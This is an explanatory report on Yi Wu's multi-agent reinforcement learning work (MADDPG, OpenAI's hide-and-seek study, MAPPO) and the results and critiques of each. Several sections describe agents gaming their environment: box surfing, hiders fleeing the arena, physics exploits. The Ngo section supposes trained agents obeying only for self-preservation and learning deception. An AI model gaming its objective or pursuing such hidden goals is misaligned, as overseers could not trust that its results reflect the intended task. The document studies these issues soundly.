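# Yi Wu's multi-agent reinforcement learning research and emergent behaviour

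## Yi Wu's early work and how several agents learn together, up to 2017

Yi Wu is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and especially on what happens when several such programs, called agents, learn in the same environment. He co-authored MADDPG (2017) and MAPPO (2021), two methods for training groups of agents. He also co-authored OpenAI's hide-and-seek study (2019), in which simulated players learned to use tools without being directly rewarded for using them.

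A designer who trains an AI system by reward chooses how behaviour is scored but not the behaviour itself, so training may produce something the designer did not foresee or would have ruled out. With several agents the designer has even less control, because the best behaviour for each depends on what the others have learned. Wu's papers are mostly about getting such training to work, and only occasionally about its dangers. They are useful for studying this problem because their environments are small enough to check exactly what the reward contained and what the agents did.

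Wu studied at Tsinghua and then took a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*Yi Wu 0013*). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was one of his mentors there, according to the interview in KrASIA's *What will define AI?* Wu was at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020, according to the biography for his talk *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Wu, 2025). Tsinghua University's staff page, *Yi Wu*, lists him as an assistant professor at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS). In the KrASIA interview, Wu recalls joining the Tsinghua faculty in October 2018, before the dates given for his doctorate and his time at OpenAI, so he had probably accepted the post by then and took it up later.

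Before MADDPG, the papers dblp lists for Wu cover sparse statistical models, a compiler for probabilistic programs (written with Russell and others), and *Value Iteration Networks*, a neural network design that contains a planning computation. *Value Iteration Networks*, with Aviv Tamar as first author, won the best paper award at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2016. MADDPG is the first paper listed there about several agents learning at once.

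### Learning from reward

A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, with a charger in cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns nothing. The robot's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, at first gives left and right equal probability. Sometimes these random moves take the robot to cell 5, and the learning algorithm then raises the probability of the moves that came before. After enough episodes, the robot moves right from every cell.

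A single reward at the end gives little information about which earlier moves helped. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the value function or critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor, say 0.9, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. Under the trained policy, cell 4 is worth 1, cell 3 0.9 and cell 2 0.81. A move from cell 3 to cell 4 raises the prediction, and the algorithm can learn from that rise without waiting for the episode to end. Researchers call a method with both networks "actor-critic", where the policy is the actor. After training, the robot needs only the policy.

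A designer can add a second robot and reward it for catching the first. The designer could instead write the chaser's rules by hand, but a fixed chaser stops being a useful opponent once the runner can always beat it. In self-play, the agents train against copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do.

### Why several learners are harder to train than one

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wider corridor, and each must keep to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. Robot B currently keeps right 70% of the time, so robot A's expected reward is 0.7 for keeping right and 0.3 for keeping left, and A's policy shifts to the right. But B is learning too, and a few unlucky collisions may have led it to keep right only 30% of the time. Keeping right is then worth only 0.3 to A, so A's earlier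 experience is out of date even though the corridor hasn't changed.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) begin *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* with this problem, known as non-stationarity. It particularly hurts Q-learning, a family of methods that estimate the value of each action, often from stored experience, because that experience describes partners and opponents whose behaviour has since changed.

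Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly in whatever direction the sampled episodes favour. Their problem is instead that their estimates get noisier as the number of agents grows. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which each of N agents picks one of two actions at random, and the group earns a reward only if everyone picks the right one. An episode without reward leaves the policies unchanged, so the chance that a single episode moves them in the right direction is 0.5^N. That is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten.

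### Emergent and unintended behaviour

This report distinguishes four terms for surprising behaviour that writers on the subject often use interchangeably. Emergent behaviour is a strategy that agents develop through training although the reward does not specify it. Unintended behaviour is behaviour that the designers did not expect or want, whether or not it earns reward. An environment exploit relies on a flaw or oversight in the simulator or the rules. Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing what the score was meant to measure.

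The corridor example shows how these differ. A runner that learns to feint by stepping one way and doubling back shows emergent behaviour, because the reward depends only on whether it is caught. The designer of a game of tag would welcome this behaviour. A robot whose policy settles early on pushing against the left wall, because it has never found the charger, shows unintended behaviour that earns no reward.

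If the simulator has a bug that puts the robot in cell 5 when it steps left out of cell 1, a policy that goes left is an environment exploit. It isn't reward hacking, because the robot does end up at the charger, which is what the score was meant to reward. If the simulator is sound but the designer forgets to end the episode and gives a reward of 1 for every entry into cell 5, the robot hacks the reward by stepping out and back in for as long as it runs, without ever charging. One could also call this reward rule an oversight, and in practice the line between exploits and reward hacking is blurry. It helps to ask whether the fault lies in the simulated world or in the score.

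### MADDPG

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) extends DDPG, a single-agent actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as how hard to push in each direction. A 2025 Innovators Under 35 award profile, *Yi Wu*, describes Wu as a co-developer of the method, and the MADDPG paper lists Ryan Lowe and Wu as equal contributors.

During training, a simulator provides every agent's observations and actions, but in use each agent has only its own observations. The critic is used only in training, so it can receive all the agents' observations and actions, while each policy receives only what its agent will have in use. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

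In the head-on example, a critic that receives only A's action learns that keeping right is worth 0.7, then has to relearn the value as 0.3 when B's behaviour changes. A critic that receives both actions learns that the outcome is worth 1 if both keep right and 0 if A keeps right while B keeps left. These values stay correct when B's behaviour changes. In longer tasks, giving the critic all the actions only partly solves the problem. The environment's response to those actions is fixed, but the critic also predicts reward from later steps, which still depends on the other agents' changing policies.

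For agent *i*, MADDPG changes the policy in this direction:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x,a \sim D}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i^{\mu}(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the agent's policy network and $\theta_i$ its weights. $J$ is the agent's expected total discounted reward, so the left-hand side is the change in the weights that raises this total fastest. Given the agent's observation $o_i$, the policy outputs a single action $\mu_i(o_i)$ rather than a set of probabilities, which is why it is called deterministic. $Q_i^{\mu}$ is the agent's critic. Its inputs are the actions $a_1$ to $a_N$ of all N agents and $x$, which in the simplest case consists of all their observations. The superscript $\mu$ means that the critic predicts reward on the assumption that all agents follow their current policies from the next step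 on.

$D$ is the replay buffer, a store of past steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over samples from it. The vertical bar means that agent *i*'s recorded action is replaced with the one its current policy would choose, while the other agents' actions stay as recorded. The rest of the formula applies the chain rule. The gradient of $Q$ gives the change in action that would raise the critic's prediction, and the gradient of $\mu_i$ converts that into a change in the policy's weights.

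The critic has to learn as well. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\mu'}(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that agent *i* just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $x'$ is the situation one step later. The actions $a'_1$ to $a'_N$ come from slowly updated copies of all the policies, which $\mu'$ denotes, and the critic on the right-hand side is a slowly updated copy too. The copies stop the target from jumping about with every update.

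In each round of training, the agents act with some random noise so that they try new actions, and the program stores each step in the buffer. It then draws a batch of stored steps and, for each agent, moves the critic towards its target and the policy along the gradient above. Finally, it shifts the slow copies a little towards the current networks.

Each agent has its own critic, so agents can have different or even directly opposed rewards, and the same algorithm can handle cooperation, competition and mixtures of the two. However, the critic's input grows with every added agent, and its training target requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues show that an agent can instead estimate those policies from observed actions. They also found that competing agents tend to overfit to one another, learning policies that beat the current opponent but fail against a slightly different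 one. To counter this, they trained several sub-policies per agent and picked one at random for each episode.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that few people still use MADDPG, though centralised critics are now widely used. MAPPO, which Wu's group developed later, also has a centralised critic.

### What the agents learned

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in small two-dimensional worlds where agents move among landmarks. In one of these, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the target, and a listener that can move has only the speaker's signal to tell it which one to reach. The listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG, which trains each agent with a critic limited to that agent's own information. In the failed runs, the listener typically ignored the speaker and went to the middle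 of the landmarks. This behaviour was unintended, but it did not exploit a bug or inflate the score. Going to the middle is roughly the best a listener can do before the signals carry any meaning, and the speaker has no reason to make them meaningful while the listener ignores them.

The "physical deception" task has N landmarks, one of them the target, and N cooperating agents that can observe which one it is. A lone adversary must also reach the target, but has to infer which landmark it is from the other agents' movements. The cooperating agents share a reward that rises as the nearest of them approaches the target and falls as the adversary approaches it. They can hide the target by spreading out over all the landmarks, whereas an agent that heads straight for it while the others idle reveals it to the adversary.

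The paper's appendix gives the share of episodes in which each side came within a small distance of the target. With two cooperating agents and two landmarks the results were:

| Method for the cooperating agents | Method for the adversary | Agents reach target | Adversary reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
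| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

With four agents and four landmarks, the agents succeeded 81.5% of the time and the adversary 28.3% when both sides used MADDPG. When both sides used DDPG, the agents succeeded 18.4% of the time and the adversary 35.8%, even though only the agents knew which landmark was the target.

Lowe and colleagues say in the text that the MADDPG agents covered all the landmarks about 94% of the time, but the 94.4% in the table is how often the agents reached the target, which one of them could do without hiding the target from the adversary. The evidence for hiding is the adversary's success rate, which is best compared between agents facing the same kind of adversary. Against a MADDPG adversary, changing the agents from DDPG to MADDPG cut the adversary's success from 59.0% to 39.2%. Always heading for one of the two landmarks at random would succeed half the time, so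 the adversary was evidently inferring something from the DDPG agents' movements and little or nothing from the MADDPG agents'. Its success could have fallen below half because an adversary that cannot tell which landmark is the target, and whose reward depends on distance, does no worse by waiting between the two than by guessing, and from there it reaches neither.

The test is also small. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer called *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) a significant contribution but complained that too many of the experiments supporting its claims were in the appendix.

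The deceptive strategy counts as emergent because the reward contained only two distances, with no term for covering landmarks or misleading anyone. But the designers had built an environment in which deception increased the agents' reward. They hid the target from the adversary, penalised the agents when the adversary came close to it, and named the task after the solution they had in mind. The behaviour was therefore intended, and it involved neither an exploit nor reward hacking.

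"Deception" overstates what the agents do. They withhold information by covering every landmark, but they don't send a false signal. The experiment doesn't test whether their policies represent what the adversary believes. A policy that had only learned to spread out because this kept the adversary away would produce the same results.

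## Hide-and-seek, 2019: tool use and exploits that no reward named

Lowe and colleagues designed the physical deception task with a solution already in mind. In 2019, Wu and others at OpenAI built a game that allowed far more solutions and trained agents in it for hundreds of millions of rounds. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report that the agents learned to build forts, use ramps to climb into them and ride on boxes, although they were never directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

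### The game and its score

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The layout changes each game. Agents can move, grab and drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent observes other agents and objects only when they are in front of it and nothing blocks its view.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gains 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward. If the hiders stay hidden for 100 of those steps, each hider scores 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker scores −56. Agents also receive a penalty for going too far outside the arena.

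Building a fort during the first 96 steps earns no immediate reward. But training favours actions that lead to a higher total over the whole game, and a fort closed by step 96 can raise a hider's total from 56 to as much as 144. Learning to build one requires a discount factor close to 1. At 0.9, the value in the corridor example, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size, while at 0.998 it counts for about 90%. The critic also helps, because once it has learned that high scores follow closed forts, its prediction rises as soon as the last box is in place.

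### Six strategies

The agents trained by self-play with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. Hiders in the open were easy to keep in view, so they benefited from anything that blocked the seekers' line of sight. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them in place, then hiding inside.

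Chasing no longer worked, because the seekers could not see into a fort or move its locked boxes. They needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to counter this. Before the seekers could move, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the process to end at this point, since the seekers had apparently lost their only tool. Some 270 million games later, at about 380 million in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort. The team called this "box surfing". It works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking every box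 before they built anything, so the seekers had none to ride. This strategy appeared after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

Of the six strategies, only box surfing and the defence against it surprised the team. Bowen Baker, one of three researchers who designed and guided the project, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing but found it exciting. OpenAI wrote on its page about the study that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

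The teams created these problems for each other, without anyone planning the order. Each new strategy reduced the other team's reward and gave that team a harder task, while the scoring rule stayed the same. Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum. Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind had argued in a March 2019 manifesto that competition and cooperation among agents could produce innovation in this way.

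### What the strategies depended on

The six strategies emerged only under certain conditions. One was a large enough batch size, which is the amount of experience the algorithm collects before each update. Within the number of games allowed, agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples never learned to defend against ramps, while those trained with 32,000 or more did. Beyond that size, larger batches greatly reduced the hours of training but not the number of games needed. A likely reason for the threshold is that useful forts are rare accidents early in training, and a small batch contains too few of them to stand out from the noise.

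The emergence of all six strategies also depended on a varied arena. All six appeared with the full range of random layouts, team sizes and objects, but only two appeared in some of the more uniform versions. Hiders in these versions sometimes used simpler strategies, such as running away while holding a box as a shield. Varied layouts presumably matter because agents can't rely on memorised hiding places.

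As in MADDPG, training also relied on a critic that receives more information than the agent does, in this case the full state of the game. The critic can therefore predict the coming loss when a seeker pushes a ramp towards the wall of a hider's fort, which it couldn't do if it had only the view of the hider inside.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether competition was needed. They trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for novelty instead, a method known as intrinsic motivation. The program counted how often an agent had been in each state and gave larger rewards for rarer ones. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions, the agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose. When it included everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes, they interacted with the objects even less meaningfully. This supports the claim that competition directs agents towards behaviour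 that people recognise as useful, though that is a loose standard and the study compared only a few ways of rewarding novelty.

Wu's group at Tsinghua later repeated the main experiment on its own training system. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's settings for the environment, the network and the learning algorithm. Their agents learned to chase, build forts, use ramps and lock ramps away, in that order. The researchers report no box surfing, which had taken OpenAI's agents more than three times as many games to learn as ramp defence. The reproduction therefore confirms the strategies that OpenAI's team had expected, but not the two surprising ones.

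SRL was designed to speed up training, which involves simulating games, running the policy to choose actions, and updating the networks. It can run each of these jobs on the machines that suit it best. Mei and colleagues reached ramp defence up to three times faster than OpenAI when running the policy on ordinary processors (CPUs), and up to five times faster when using graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI had released neither its system nor the amount of hardware it used, so Mei and colleagues had to compare their times with its published ones. Some of the gain could come from more or better machines.

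The researchers also tried an arena twice the size, where agents had to search further for objects in the same preparation time. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the resources halved that time when CPUs ran the policy, but made little difference when GPUs ran it. The largest run used over 15,000 CPU cores and 32 GPUs.

### How general was the tool use?

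Reward is a poor measure of progress in a game like this because when hiders and seekers improve at the same rate, neither team's average reward changes, just as if both had stopped learning. Baker and colleagues therefore gave trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. Two were building tasks, one moving boxes onto marked spots and the other making a shelter around an object. The other three tested memory and navigation: counting objects that had gone out of view; finding a box, locking it and returning to the start; and locking several boxes in an order the agent had to discover.

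The researchers compared agents that had first played hide-and-seek, agents that had first trained to seek novelty, and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the others on three of the five tasks. They did not do best at shelter building, although it was the task most like what they had already done millions of times.

This is weak evidence for a general ability to use tools. OpenAI concluded that the agents could place boxes precisely enough to build a shelter within the game but couldn't apply the skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks' way of representing boxes, walls and other agents carried over, but that the building skills were too entangled with the rest of the game to do so. Rohin Shah suggested another reason in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research.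 Each hide-and-seek strategy beats all the earlier ones, so an agent needs only the latest and can forget the rest, which may leave it with fewer skills to bring to a new task. Transfer might be better from an environment where agents had to recognise and answer several strategies.

Outside researchers raised similar doubts. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work imitates evolution, which fits an agent to one niche, or the ability of humans and other animals to solve problems they have never met. The transfer results fit the comparison with evolution better. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the AI company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the study and doubted that it was surprising after AI successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. The method was standard, but hide-and-seek added an open-ended physical world in which the designers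 could see unplanned strategies appear.

Much of Wu's own work on the study was on these comparisons. The contribution note on the paper's first page credits Wu with the navigation tasks in the transfer tests, the intrinsic-motivation comparisons, and contributions to unspecified variants of the environment. Other people did most of the work on the hide-and-seek game itself and the first results on tool use.

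### Unforeseen strategies and exploits

All six strategies are emergent, since the reward names none of them, but they do not all use the simulated world as the designers meant it to work. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps a list called *Specification Gaming Examples*, and its entry on hide-and-seek describes four ways in which agents took advantage of the simulator. Together with the surprises that involve no flaw, they sort as follows:

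| Behaviour | What made it possible | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock every box before building | The locking rule, working as designed | Unforeseen strategy |
| Hiders trap the seekers in a food-protection game | Boxes that can shut agents in as well as out | Unforeseen strategy |
| Seekers ride on boxes | Agents can push themselves along while off the ground | Environment exploit |
| Hiders take a box and run away endlessly | Leaving the arena cost nothing | Environment exploit |
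| Hiders remove ramps from the arena altogether | Flaws in how the simulator handles contact | Environment exploit |
| Seekers run a ramp into a wall and launch themselves upwards | Flaws in how the simulator handles contact | Environment exploit |

Box surfing is the hardest of these behaviours to classify. Baker and colleagues present it as one of the six stages of tool use, but in their discussion they also list it among the unwanted ways agents exploit small inaccuracies in an environment. Both descriptions are accurate, because bringing a box to a distant ramp takes the kind of planning the researchers hoped to see, while the ride itself depends on an oversight about forces that lets agents drag a box while standing on it, which a person couldn't do with a real crate.

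The runaway hiders are borderline for another reason, since their escape could be blamed either on the world for lacking an outer wall or on the score for lacking a penalty. According to Krakovna's list, they appeared only in rare cases, and only when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The team fixed the problem by adding a penalty to the score. Still, none of the four exploits is reward hacking, because the score was meant to measure whether the seekers could see the hiders, and it did so correctly throughout.

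The food-protection game gives the clearest example of an unforeseen strategy that did not depend on a flaw. The hiders had to keep food from the seekers instead of staying out of sight. The designers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but they trapped the seekers, which protects the food just as well. Baker and colleagues also varied the penalty for leaving the arena. The penalty affected how early in training the trapping appeared, but it appeared in either case.

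### A warning or a success?

AI safety writers have cited the study as a small example of a larger danger, specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists "surfing" on boxes as an example, alongside a boat in a racing game that circles a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race. On this reading, hide-and-seek is a warning about misspecified goals, because designers who can't foresee what agents will do with a few boxes and ramps have little hope of doing so in a richer world.

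Unlike the boat, which never finishes the race, the box-surfing seekers do find the hiders. Krakovna's post introducing the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserves the term for clear hacks that fail to solve the problem as the designer intended. Whether box surfing qualifies depends on what the designers of hide-and-seek intended. The agents succeeded by unexpected means if the goal was seekers that find hiders, but they failed if the goal was skills that would carry over to the physical world, because box surfing works only in a simulator with that oversight. The team wanted both, which may be why it reported the behaviour as both an achievement and a defect.

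Others read the study mainly as a success. The Alignment Newsletter listed it under "Other progress in AI", apart from its alignment items, and Shah's comments covered the amount of computing required and forgetting, but not exploits. Krakovna and colleagues also allow for this view. Their subtitle calls specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity", and the same search produced both box surfing and forts.

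The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) doesn't depend on whether box surfing counts as a hack. Ngo considers how training many agents together might one day produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive skills like those of humans. Ngo predicts that the most interesting behaviour of such systems won't be directly rewarded, because much of the pressure on each agent comes from the others. Designers could penalise undesirable behaviour, but it is unclear what "desirable" means in a simulated world whose tasks don't matter in themselves. For example, whether trapping the seekers is bad or excellent behaviour depends on whether the designers wanted forts or safe food.

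Ngo doesn't discuss hide-and-seek, but the study offers some evidence on penalties. A penalty for leaving the arena dealt with the hiders who ran away. Changing the boundary penalty in the food-protection game didn't prevent trapping, which is unsurprising because agents can trap someone without leaving the arena. Designers have to know about a behaviour before they can aim a penalty at it, and they learned of box surfing only after 380 million games.

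Ngo proposed training agents to have a general motivation to obey instead of penalising behaviours one by one. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world, often ones that conflict with the agents' existing tendencies, and reward the agents for obeying. A commenter on the post objected that agents might obey only as a means to goals they already had, such as self-preservation. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that introducing instructions early in training would reduce it. The hide-and-seek experiments can't settle this, because the agents received no instructions and nobody tested whether they had goals beyond the game.

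In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo adds that competition between humans may have produced deception and the desire for power, so training AI systems against one another could be an especially dangerous way to build them. Ngo offers the claims for investigation and doesn't endorse them all as stated. One reader replied that honesty arose among humans in the same way, and another replied that it arose only because it benefited groups. Hide-and-seek has a little of both competition and group benefit, since the teams have opposed rewards and teammates share a reward. The agents did cooperate with their teammates, but the shared reward gave them no reason to do otherwise.

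## MAPPO and how agents settle on one way to cooperate, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents with PPO on a vast number of simulated games. University researchers with a single machine mostly avoided PPO when several agents had to learn together, because they believed it wasted too much data. PPO learns only from games that the current policy has just played, and discards them after a few updates. Off-policy methods, such as MADDPG with its replay buffer, can learn from each step many times.

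In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested this belief on cooperative tasks and found that PPO usually needed about as much data as competing methods. Chao Yu of Tsinghua and Akash Velu of Berkeley are joint first authors, and Wu is one of three joint advisers. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is ordinary PPO with a critic that receives global information, as in MADDPG and hide-and-seek. The team did not claim it as a new algorithm, and much of the paper is about how to set it up.

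### One update, step by step

The agents first play a batch of games with their current policies while the program records each observation, action and reward. For each action, the program then computes the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

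One batch is thin evidence, though, and a large change based on it can ruin a policy. PPO therefore maximises an objective that stops rewarding change beyond a limit:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right] + \sigma\,\mathbb{E}[S]$$

Here $\rho$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it, and $A$ is the advantage. The clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the agents' steps in the batch. $S$ measures how random the policy's choices are, and including it with a small weight $\sigma$ keeps the agents trying alternatives.

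Suppose the clip limit $\epsilon$ is 0.2, an action has an advantage of +2, and its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives 3.0, while clipping the ratio to 1.2 first gives 2.4. The objective takes the smaller value, 2.4. Raising the probability further would leave it at 2.4, so this sample no longer contributes to the policy update. If the advantage were −2, the products would be −3.0 and −2.4, and the objective would take −3.0, the unclipped one. The sample would then still lower the action's probability, as it should, because the policy has made a bad action more likely.

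The critic trains on the same batch to predict the rewards that followed. It uses only the situation, whereas MADDPG's critic also uses the agents' actions. With parameter sharing, agents of the same type usually share one policy network and one critic, so each agent's experience trains all of them.

Yu and colleagues identified five factors that strongly affect the results:

- Rescaling the critic's targets to a steady range never hurt and often helped.
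- The critic should receive both global information and details specific to each agent.
- The program should make at most ten passes over each batch on hard tasks, and avoid cutting the batch into smaller pieces.
- The clip limit should stay below 0.2, a common value for single agents.
- The batch must be large. Below a critical size performance was poor, much as in hide-and-seek.

The team suspects that fewer passes and tighter clipping help because they make each agent change more slowly, which gives its partners a steadier target. This explanation would fit the non-stationarity problem that MADDPG addressed, but the experiments compare only performance and don't test it.

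### Results from one desktop computer

The experiments covered four benchmarks and ran on a desktop machine with a 64-core processor and one GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. In the particle worlds from the MADDPG paper, MAPPO did about as well as its main rival, QMix. QMix estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. The football tasks are short attacking scenes. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints.

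The team also tested independent PPO (IPPO), in which the critic receives only the agent's own observation. Some of the results, as win rates for StarCraft, success rates for football and average points out of 25 for Hanabi, were:

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | QMix | Another rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% | RODE, 78.1% |
| StarCraft, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% | RODE, 96.8% |
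| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% | RODE, 96.8% |
| Football, 3v.1 | 88.0% | same method | 8.1% | CDS, 76.6% |
| Hanabi, two players | 23.89 | 24.00 | not tested | SAD, 23.87 |
| Hanabi, five players | 23.04 | 20.75 | not tested | SAD, 22.06 |

The map names give the two armies, so in 6h_vs_8z six units face eight. RODE's figures come from shorter training. After the same amount of training, MAPPO matched RODE's 78.1% on 6h_vs_8z but reached only 75.0% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, compared with RODE's 96.8%. Both methods' results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z varied a lot between runs.

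IPPO nearly matched MAPPO on most StarCraft maps, so the central critic can't explain much of PPO's success there. The critic mattered more in Hanabi, and its effect grew with each added player. In that game, MAPPO's critic receives the agent's own cards, which the agent can only infer from other players' hints. In football, each agent already observes the whole game, so the two methods are identical.

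### Predictable maps and later comparisons

The main criticism concerns StarCraft, the benchmark with the most maps in the study. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number. These policies could only play back a learned sequence of actions, but on several maps they won as often as policies with full observations, because the units always started in the same places. On four maps neither MAPPO nor QMix could learn a good policy this way. One of those was 6h_vs_8z, so the criticism does not undermine MAPPO's best-known result. The size of MAPPO's lead over QMix is less certain, because Ellis and colleagues also cite work in which value-based methods did well on every map.

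Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the teams and starting positions. QMix generally did better than MAPPO on it, by a wide margin in two scenarios and mostly by learning faster in the others. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. Each method had only three runs per scenario, and MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to other benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained MAPPO and IPPO agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios, including versions of both StarCraft benchmarks, Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Memory improved the score in only 43% of them. In the rest, an agent could do just as well by reacting to what it observed at that moment, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that agents have learned to infer what they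 cannot see.

In more recent comparisons, MAPPO is reliable but often not the best. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents and ranked MAPPO among the four most consistent. Three other methods beat it in a simulated warehouse. In a cooperative version of Pong it scored 13 against the best method's 200, and in one Overcooked kitchen it scored 0.3 while MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method, scored 488. They used default settings for MAPPO, which may have held it back, although their preliminary tests suggested that tuning made little difference. Despite its reputation for wasting data, MAPPO was quick, taking 28 hours on average in Overcooked against 86 for QMix.

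In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) found that the two PPO methods, IPPO and MAPPO, were both strong in most of eight battle scenarios, and that IPPO did better than MAPPO in three. In the simulated drone games of *VolleyBots* (2025), MAPPO completed all three cooperative tasks while QMix and MADDPG failed. Researchers still treat MAPPO as a standard method. *GRASP* (2026) presents an add-on that improves MAPPO's StarCraft results, and *GARDEN* (2026), which studies automatic reward design, uses MAPPO to train the agents in its experiments.

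Yu and colleagues measured scores and how much data the agents needed to reach them, but did not study unintended behaviour. A reader can't tell from an 88% win rate how the agents won, or whether a different strategy would have suited their designers better.

### One network, two roles

The two robots in the wide corridor could share one policy, because both can keep right. If the corridor is too narrow for two, one robot has to wait while the other goes. Either robot can wait, so there are two equally good solutions, and both require the robots to behave differently from each other.

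In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fu, Yu and colleagues, with Wu as last author, reduce this to what they call the XOR game. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and earn 1 only if their choices differ. If both use the same policy, which picks action 1 with probability $\alpha$, their choices differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This is highest at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the agents still fail half the time.

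QMix and similar methods have trouble here even with separate networks. They require the team's best joint action to combine the actions that each agent individually rates highest. If agent 1 rates action 1 above action 2, the method has to undervalue the solution in which agent 1 picks action 2. If both agents rate their two actions equally, it has to value all four combinations equally, including the two that earn nothing. Separate policies trained by policy gradient do reach a solution, and their random starting weights determine which one.

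The team then built Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents must cross a one-lane bridge in opposite directions. The best possible score is −0.48. Agents with a shared policy averaged −0.64 and QMix averaged −1.18. Agents with separate policies reached −0.48, as did agents that shared a network but also received an identity number as input, which lets the network treat the two agents differently.

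On the StarCraft map 5m_vs_6m, adding identity numbers raised the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%. Fully separate networks reached 44.4%, probably because each had less experience to learn from. Identity numbers made no real difference on the map MMM2, but Fu and colleagues recommend always including them.

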